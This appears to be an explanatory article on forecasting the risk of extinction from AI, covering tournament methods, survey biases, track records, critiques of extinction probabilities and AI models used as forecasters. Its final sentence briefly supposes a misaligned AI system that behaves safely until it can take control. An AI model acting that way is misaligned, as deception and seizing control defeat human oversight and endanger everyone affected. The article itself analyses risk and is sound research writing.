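The format of the answer also matters. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) recommends frequencies, such as 3 in 10,000, over percentages for risks below 1%, because small percentages need decimals. But it warns against comparing risks written as "1 in x", because some readers think a 1 in 700 chance is bigger than a 1 in 500 chance. A survey that switched from percentages to "1 in x" odds could therefore reduce mistakes with decimals but introduce mistakes in comparing risks.

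There is also a good reason not to give extremely low probabilities. A forecaster who reasons their way to a tiny number should consider the chance that the reasoning is wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, apply this idea to safety calculations for the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. In general:

P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

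Suppose someone argues that a risk is one in a billion, but there is a one-in-1,000 chance that the argument is flawed and the risk is really 1%. The total risk is then about one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the original figure. By the same reasoning, someone who puts the chance of extinction from AI at one in 30 million, and would put it at 1% if their reasons turned out to be wrong, must think the chance of being wrong is no more than one in 300,000. Few people could justify that much confidence about a technology that doesn't exist yet.

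In September 2024 Karger said that the institute had not yet tried reference events on experts or superforecasters. The effect on superforecasters would probably be much smaller than on the public, because they have more practice with probabilities and some sceptics in the 2023 collaboration were willing to give very small ones. But the tournament's AI experts and superforecasters differed only eightfold on extinction by 2100, so a tiny fraction of the effect on the public would be enough to close that gap or greatly widen it.

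Karger also described a larger experiment, led by his colleague Pavel Atanasov, on how best to ask for small probabilities. Among the few hundred participants so far, some methods were producing more accurate answers than others, but Karger didn't know whether the result would last. *Identify and validate better methods of eliciting low-probability forecasts* suggests recalculating the tournament's results without the people who handle small probabilities badly, as another check.

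Payment might have improved the tournament's forecasts too. The organisers paid for accuracy on short-run questions, but not for the headline forecasts of extinction, which were participants' own beliefs. In a separate experiment on short-run questions, Karger and his colleagues divided 1,500 members of the public into three groups. One group was paid nothing for accuracy, one was paid for matching real outcomes, and one was paid for matching superforecasters' answers. The two paid groups did about equally well, and both did better than the unpaid one.

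### Who accepts an invitation and who stays

A survey of specialists can mislead even if every answer is careful. Suppose a field has 1,000 experts, of whom 200 put the risk of disaster at 10% and 800 put it at 0.5%. If 45% of the worried experts and 10% of the others accept an invitation, 90 worried experts and 80 others will respond. The mean will be 5.5% instead of 2.4%, and the median will be 10% instead of 0.5%. Medians protect well against a few extreme answers, but they can be badly wrong when one side is more willing to take part.

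This kind of bias could have affected the Delphi study. The researchers invited 826 people directly or through other participants' recommendations, and 163 of them, or 20%, completed the survey. About 109 other respondents came through professional networks and a public form where people could nominate themselves. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried than other experts. Letting experts rate only the risks they specialised in may have added to the effect. It also meant that as few as 34 people rated some risks.

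The 2022 tournament also relied partly on volunteers. *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament* was an open call, and the organisers contacted universities, companies and think tanks. About 500 people applied, and research assistants decided which of them were experts. Karger calls the result a convenience sample, meaning people who were available and willing, and doesn't claim that it represents experts in general. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

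People who study a danger may rate it higher because they understand it better. They may also have chosen the subject because they were already worried, and a career spent imagining disasters can make disasters seem more likely. Like AI experts, the tournament's nuclear experts rated the danger they study higher than superforecasters did. They gave a 0.55% chance of extinction from nuclear weapons by 2100, more than seven times the superforecasters' 0.074%. This pattern alone can't show who is right, because it would appear whether experts knew more or had entered the field already worried.

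Dropouts can also change the result. About half of the tournament's experts dropped out, compared with about a fifth of the superforecasters. In the first stage, the AI experts' median for extinction by 2100 was 6% and the superforecasters' was 0.5%. By the end, they were 3% and 0.38%. The gap may have narrowed partly because of who left, since a group's median can fall without anyone changing their mind. If five experts start at 1%, 3%, 6%, 10% and 20%, their median is 6%. If the two most worried then leave, it drops to 3%.

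Karger accepts that dropout was a serious problem for measuring how people's views changed. He is less worried about the final forecasts, because the participants who stayed hardly changed their minds and he thinks those who left would not have changed theirs much either. For a later study of nuclear risk, the institute decided to survey about 100 experts instead of asking them to debate online for four months.

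### Shallow discussion and general pessimism

Participants complained about the discussions of AI. One, whom the organisers had classed as a superforecaster, said that only about a third of their group took part, and that one member thought extinction was impossible unless God decided to end the world. Another thought most people who were worried about AI had only a superficial understanding of machine learning. A biology expert admitted to copying other people's forecasts on AI, having little to add. Copied forecasts make a group look more certain than it is, because repeating an estimate adds no evidence.

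Karger read many of the discussions as they happened and found some excellent and others like "two 10-year-olds arguing about something they didn't really understand". In one typical exchange, an expert based a forecast on a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, and a superforecaster replied that one philosopher's opinion wasn't evidence. Karger thinks the tournament should have asked fewer questions and organised the debates better, though he notes that critics can say of any study that people should have spent longer on it. Better discussion might have made individual forecasts more reliable, but the much more intensive debate in 2023 did little to reduce the disagreement.

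In the tournament, people who gave a high probability to one danger also tended to give high probabilities to the others. Those most worried about engineered diseases were also more worried about nuclear war and AI. Karger suggests that some people see the world as fragile and others as resilient. If governments are bad at preventing disasters, for example, every danger is greater. The dangers may also be connected, because AI could help someone design a virus or make a nuclear war more likely. He accepts that general optimism or pessimism could produce the same pattern, and he sees no way to tell these explanations apart with the tournament's data.

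Forecasters' estimates may also differ because people use small numbers differently. Suppose two people both think that AI, nuclear war and disease are each very unlikely to cause extinction. One writes 1% for all three, and the other writes one in a million. Their answers will be perfectly correlated across the three dangers and differ 10,000-fold, even though they may disagree only about which number "very unlikely" means. Researchers could test for this by also asking about events with known probabilities, such as deaths from lightning. If the people with the highest estimates for AI also greatly overestimate the danger from lightning, part of the disagreement about AI is probably about how to use numbers.

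## What track records can settle

Nobody can grade the tournament's forecasts for 2100 yet, but 38 of its 172 questions had answers by mid-2025. If the most accurate forecasters on those questions had given similar estimates of extinction risk, that would be a reason to trust those estimates. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering questions in their own field. The most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

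Both groups did much better than a sample of educated members of the public. A typical person in that sample would have ranked about 97th among 100 tournament participants.

### Errors about AI and climate technology

Both groups expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. The table shows the probabilities each group had assigned to the results AI later achieved.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
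|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Each result was between two and four times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. If the four results were independent pieces of evidence, multiplying these ratios would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four results reflect the same general improvement in language models, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four, and the true ratio is probably much lower.

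The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year. The superforecasters expected 320,000 tonnes and the experts expected 600,000.

The experts expected faster change in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Their better AI forecasts may therefore be partly due to general optimism about technology, as well as knowledge of the subject.

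Individual experts and superforecasters failed to beat two simple rules, which were to predict no change and to predict that the current trend would continue. These rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that the medians beat the no-change rule, but no evidence that they beat the trend rule.

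The no-change rule would give human extinction a 0% chance, as it would any disaster that has never happened. Forecasting well over a few quiet years is therefore poor evidence of being able to judge the risk of such disasters, for cautious people as much as for simple rules.

The Forecasting Research Institute also compared each participant's accuracy on short-run questions with their estimates of long-run risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Short-run skill could still be relevant, because the scores are based on only 38 questions, several of them about the same trend in AI. Scores that measure skill this roughly tend to make real correlations look weaker. But so far the scores give no reason to prefer the low estimates or the high ones.

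More questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. A "yes" would be nine times as likely under the experts' forecast as under the superforecasters', but a "no" would hardly distinguish the groups, because it would be only about 1.09 times as likely under the superforecasters' forecast.

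### Why slow forecasts of AI needn't mean low forecasts of risk

The superforecasters underestimated AI progress, but that would mean their extinction estimates are also too low only if they doubted extinction because they doubted AI's abilities. However, in the survey after the tournament, the median superforecaster put extinction by 2100 at only 1% even assuming AGI by 2070, half the experts' estimate without that assumption.

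Faster progress gave the sceptics in the 2023 collaboration even less reason to change their views. The typical sceptic already expected AI to outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. They doubted that such AI would kill everyone, and an AI winning a gold medal in mathematics is little evidence about that.

Speed does matter to people who think a fast transition is more dangerous than a slow one, as LEAP's median expert does. AI capabilities can also affect risk estimates more directly. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025) reports forecasts by 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI gained several abilities, such as matching a leading team of virologists at solving laboratory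 problems. If such AI arrived this year, someone who shared these views but had expected it to be decades away would have to raise their estimate fivefold.

A run of bad forecasts may also show that someone doesn't understand the technology. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a Metaculus employee who used to work at the Forecasting Research Institute, suggests that people who are always surprised by AI progress may not deserve trust when they dismiss AI as hype. This is a fair objection to a sceptic who expects AI to stall, but a weaker one to a sceptic who expects very capable AI and thinks governments will control it, because benchmark scores don't test opinions about governments.

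### Forecasts over 25 years

A few forecasts have run long enough to show how accuracy changes over decades. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored predictions that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 people made in 1997. The forecasters estimated the chance that various countries would openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also estimated the chance that borders would move or regions would break away. The researchers chose these subjects because they change slowly, which gives long-range forecasters a reasonable chance of being right.

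The table gives average Brier scores, where lower is better. The last row for each subject shows the score for always predicting no change.

| Subject and forecaster | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons: other forecasters | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear weapons: no change | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Borders: specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
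| Borders: other forecasters | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: no change | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

Accuracy fell with time on both subjects, about two and a half times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons. Expertise helped only with nuclear weapons. Over 25 years, the nuclear specialists gave an average probability of 72% to the cases where a country became a declared nuclear power and 9% to those where it didn't. The other forecasters gave 52% and 13%. The specialists were therefore better at telling the cases apart, and didn't simply give every country a higher probability.

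Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the difference may arise because the engineering needed to build a bomb follows well-understood principles, while the politics of secession doesn't. Extinction from AI would depend on both engineering and politics, and researchers understand the engineering of advanced AI much less well than that of a bomb. The study therefore supports deferring to AI specialists only slightly.

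The study is also small. Only three countries (India, Pakistan and North Korea) became declared nuclear powers in the period, so the specialists' advantage depends heavily on those cases. Forecasters spent roughly a minute on each country, could answer only in steps of 10 percentage points, and were told to round very small probabilities down to zero. About 65% of answers were zero. The non-specialists were highly educated but had not been selected for forecasting accuracy, so the study doesn't compare experts with superforecasters.

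The 1997 group also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. The specialists' average was 11% within 25 years and the others' was 18%. Nobody used one, so the specialists scored better. If a nuclear war had broken out before 2007, they would have scored worse, with a Brier score of 0.85 against 0.73, averaged over the 10-year and 25-year questions. A single event can reverse a ranking like this, so forecasters who gave catastrophes low odds may have good records only because none has happened yet.

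Although the specialists had the better record, they put the chance of nuclear use within 100 years at 40%, almost the same as the others' 42%. Forecasts were much more closely tied to people's general views of nuclear deterrence. Those who thought it fragile gave much higher probabilities (the correlation was 0.77 in magnitude). The 2023 collaboration similarly found that disagreements about AI came largely from differences in worldview.

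### What it means to predict other forecasters well

The tournament's reciprocal scores, which measure how well people predicted others' forecasts, support lower estimates of the risk that AI causes extinction than its accuracy scores do. The superforecasters with the best reciprocal scores gave a lower risk than superforecasters in general did.

The case for trusting this group is that predicting thoughtful people's answers requires understanding the evidence and how others will read it, which should also lead to better forecasts. If so, participants who were accurate on the resolved questions might be expected to give low risk estimates, as this group did, but they didn't. This is only indirect evidence against the idea, because someone could be good at judging arguments about extinction without being good at predicting the price of hydrogen.

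The same pattern could appear without any difference in skill. People tend to assume that others think as they do. Suppose most of a group puts a risk near 0.4%. A member who believes 0.3% and guesses that others agree will score well, while a member who believes 20% and guesses that the others are at 10% will score badly. People would then score well for holding the common view, whatever it was. Many superforecasters also know one another, which could have helped them.

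These explanations could all be partly true. To tell them apart, researchers could study people who hold unusual views but still predict the majority's forecasts well, since those people can't be assuming that others agree with them. If these people also tended to lower their estimates as they learned more, that would favour the first explanation.

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raise a more general objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They note that reciprocal scoring works only if more effort brings people closer to the truth and if they have no easier way to guess what others will say. They doubt the first assumption for AI extinction because there is so little evidence to study. The second may no longer hold either, because the tournament published its medians and future forecasters can start from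 those. If estimates become more similar in later tournaments, the reason may only be that forecasters have read the same report.

### The case against extinction probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments shouldn't base policy on any of these numbers. Forecasters can usually justify a probability by pointing to similar past events, as insurers do with car accidents. Choosing which events to compare always involves some judgement, but they argue that no past event is similar enough to use for AI. Neither the extinction of other species nor the industrial revolution shows how likely people are to build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

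A reliable theory can make up for a lack of past cases. No asteroid has wiped out humanity, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out how often large ones occur. They can also use physics to estimate roughly how large an impact would have to be to cause a global catastrophe. Forecasters have no comparable model of how AI will develop or how governments will respond to it, and the tournament's participants mostly didn't use quantitative models.

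Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster's record can't show whether that person exaggerates rare dangers. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives an answer below 1%. If the true probabilities range evenly from 0% to 100%, the two forecasters' answers differ on only one question in a hundred, and then only slightly. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that telling the two apart with confidence would take about a hundred million questions with a logarithmic score, and about a trillion with the Brier score.

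A test made up only of very rare events would need far fewer forecasts. Suppose someone gives a 1% chance to each of 500 unrelated events whose true chance is one in a million. If the forecasts were right, about five of the events would happen, and there would be only a 0.7% chance that none did. In fact, almost certainly none will. Researchers could therefore detect a habit of exaggerating small probabilities. They still couldn't show that someone with sound judgement about lightning or plane crashes also has sound judgement about AI, so they would still need to find cases similar to AI.

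The logarithmic scoring rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who puts 0% on something that happens. Narayanan and Kapoor think this encourages unsure forecasters to give answers near the top of their range. Tetlock and colleagues recommend this rule for catastrophes, because missing one is much worse for society than a false alarm.

The rule rewards forecasters for reporting the mean of the possibilities they have in mind. Someone who thinks a risk is equally likely to be 0.001% or 2% should answer about 1%. That is the right probability to act on if both possibilities are equally likely, though it may sound alarmist beside the lower figure. But nobody can check whether they are equally likely.

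In 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor republished the essay because talk of extinction probabilities had spread and they saw no improvement in the methods behind them. Their objection is narrower than the essay's title may suggest. They support forecasts of benchmark scores and economic effects, which can be checked against what happens. For example, anyone can now see that the tournament's forecasts of AI benchmarks were poor. They also don't accuse forecasters of trying to mislead anyone, and Narayanan advises LEAP, which he considers extremely valuable.

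### Deciding without a reliable number

People who reject the numbers still have to describe the danger in words. *A case for nuanced risk assessment* points out that readers interpret words such as "negligible" very differently, and that a number at least makes the disagreement visible.

The same article gives the hypothetical example of an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day. One person, who had given such an attack a 1% chance, raises their estimate of extinction risk after the attack from one in a million to one in a thousand. Another, who had given it an 80% chance, moves from 10% to 10.2%. The first person's numbers are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of moving to one in a thousand implies a risk of at least one in 100,000, ten times their original estimate. This error rather helps the article's argument, because nobody could have found it if the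 person had said only that they would become "more worried".

*A case for nuanced risk assessment* also defends forecasts of unusual events. Metaculus forecasters put the chance that Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023 at 34% in mid-December 2021 and 70% by 11 February 2022, two weeks before the full-scale invasion. During the same months, some newspaper articles predicted that Russia wouldn't invade. This is a good argument for using probabilities when evidence arrives quickly. Forecasters could watch Russian troops gathering at the border, and they had seen Russia take Crimea in 2014. Extinction caused by AI has no equally clear sign to watch for.

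A reader of the original essay also objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident that restrictions on AI would be unnecessary or would increase the risk, as the essay claims. The reader accepted the essay's recommendation of policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, but thought governments should also make sure their policies would help if the risk were high.

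Narayanan and Kapoor treat the two sides differently because they think a government must justify limits on people's freedom with reasons the public could accept, so the burden falls on those who want restrictions. This principle concerns legitimate government and doesn't show that the risk is low.

Some decisions don't need a precise number. Suppose a safety test for new AI systems is justified if the chance of a global catastrophe from AI this century is above 0.5%. The tournament's superforecasters put that chance at 2.13% and its AI experts put it at 12%, so a government that trusted either group would require the test. But if a ban on more powerful AI were justified only above 5%, the decision would depend on which group the government trusted. Track records can't yet settle which group to trust, and Narayanan and Kapoor are mainly worried about policies that depend on that, like the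 ban.

Policymakers can also misuse a low forecast. Another reader of the essay gave the example of an asteroid heading for Earth. If everyone expects a space agency to deflect it, the forecast risk may be close to zero, but that is no reason to cancel the mission. Many sceptics gave low estimates for AI partly because they expected governments to act in time, so a government that did nothing because of those estimates would remove one of the reasons they were low.

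The economist Tim Harford, writing in the Financial Times in September 2026, asks whether exchanging such estimates is a way to start serious conversations about AI or to avoid them. He describes a computer company that carefully forecast the demand for computing power but didn't consider whether people would want it in mainframes or laptops. Even with an accurate forecast, the company would not have known what to build. Similarly, a government that knew the risk from AI was 3% still wouldn't know whether to worry more about engineered viruses or misaligned systems.

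### AI models as forecasters of AI risk

AI models can now answer these questions too, and far more often than people can. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) collects their forecasts on a dashboard every week. It uses the four eligible models with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, with at most one per model family. At its launch in September, these were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. Each model chooses its own web searches, reads the sources, and submits probabilities with a short rationale.

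The table compares the models' median forecasts of 10 September with those of LEAP's median expert from May and June.

| Probability of a global catastrophe | Within 12 months | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caused by AI: AI models | 0.01% | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |
| Caused by AI: experts | – | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Any cause: AI models | 0.04% | 1.1% | 8.5% | 19% |
| Any cause: experts | – | – | 4.2% | 10% |

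The models' forecast of AI risk by 2100 is 7.3 percentage points higher than the experts'. Subtracting AI risk from total risk leaves 6.7% for other causes in the models' forecasts and 5% in the experts', so the disagreement is mostly about AI.

The models' medians also suggest that the risk from AI will rise and then fall. They imply a risk of about 0.14% a year from late 2027 to 2030, 0.29% a year from then until 2050, and 0.14% a year in the second half of the century.

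Four models are a small sample, and all four come from two companies, so they may make the same mistakes. They can also find the published LEAP and tournament forecasts when they search the web, so they may have copied any answers that are close to the human medians.

The forecasts may also be unstable. Less than two weeks after the launch, Harford reported an AI figure for 2050 of under 5%, although the figure for all causes was still 8.5%. News could explain such a change, but so could ordinary variation in the answers of one or two models.

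The Forecasting Research Institute trusts the models mainly because of their record on short-run questions. In July 2026, its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems had roughly matched superforecasters on the institute's benchmark. Some of the benchmark's questions use regularly updated data, such as share prices, which suits systems that can look up many figures quickly. Others come from prediction markets and often require judgement about one-off events. A system from Cassi AI was the first to rank above the superforecasters' median on the market questions.

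This does not establish that AI is better. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap as large as the observed one about 41% of the time. The superforecasters last gave forecasts for the benchmark in 2024, so the institute has to estimate how they would have done on newer questions. It planned to collect new forecasts from them in autumn 2026.

The risk dashboard also doesn't use the benchmark's leading systems. Cassi's system breaks each question into parts, gathers up-to-date information and combines the answers of several models. In November 2026 Astral Codex Ten put general models such as ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind the best specialised systems. That gap may soon close, and the dashboard gives its models research tools. A larger problem is that systems can appear on the benchmark's main ranking 50 days after they submit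 their forecasts, and nobody has tested whether their accuracy lasts for 25 years.

AI forecasters might improve much further on short-run questions. *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* describes two possibilities. If the best human forecasters are already close to the limit of what anyone can predict, AI will level off at or slightly above their standard. Otherwise, it may become far better than they are. Even then, it would have shown its skill only on questions with quick answers, and it would be as uncertain as it is for people whether that skill extends to questions like extinction by 2100.

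The dashboard's conditional questions are a harder test. If models could answer them well, a government could compare the risk under different policies. The institute has published some preliminary forecasts of this kind. Experts who spoke to Astral Codex Ten thought AI was improving at conditional forecasts but was still worse than the best superforecasters.

A government also needs to know what a policy would cause, and history can't be rerun to find out. The institute is therefore testing models on Freeciv, a computer strategy game. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and play it many times to see how the outcomes differ. This can show whether a model distinguishes cause from coincidence, though a model that predicts the game well may still predict politics badly.

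AI progress has been unusually hard for both people and AI systems to predict. In the summer of 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten, leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. AI has almost certainly helped to solve one since. Some experts don't think such misses show a general problem with forecasts of AI. But if there is one, it matters for the dashboard's long-run forecasts, which depend on what future AI will be able to do.

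The dashboard should at least build a record faster than the tournament did. It includes forecasts for the next six months and for much smaller harms, with thresholds measured in deaths or equivalent illness or economic damage. Harford thinks we might learn something about larger risks from these smaller losses, as we do from small asteroid impacts. This works for asteroids because large and small impacts come from the same process. It may also work for cyberattacks and accidents, where damage ranges from trivial to enormous, but much less well for a misaligned system that behaves safely until it can take control.
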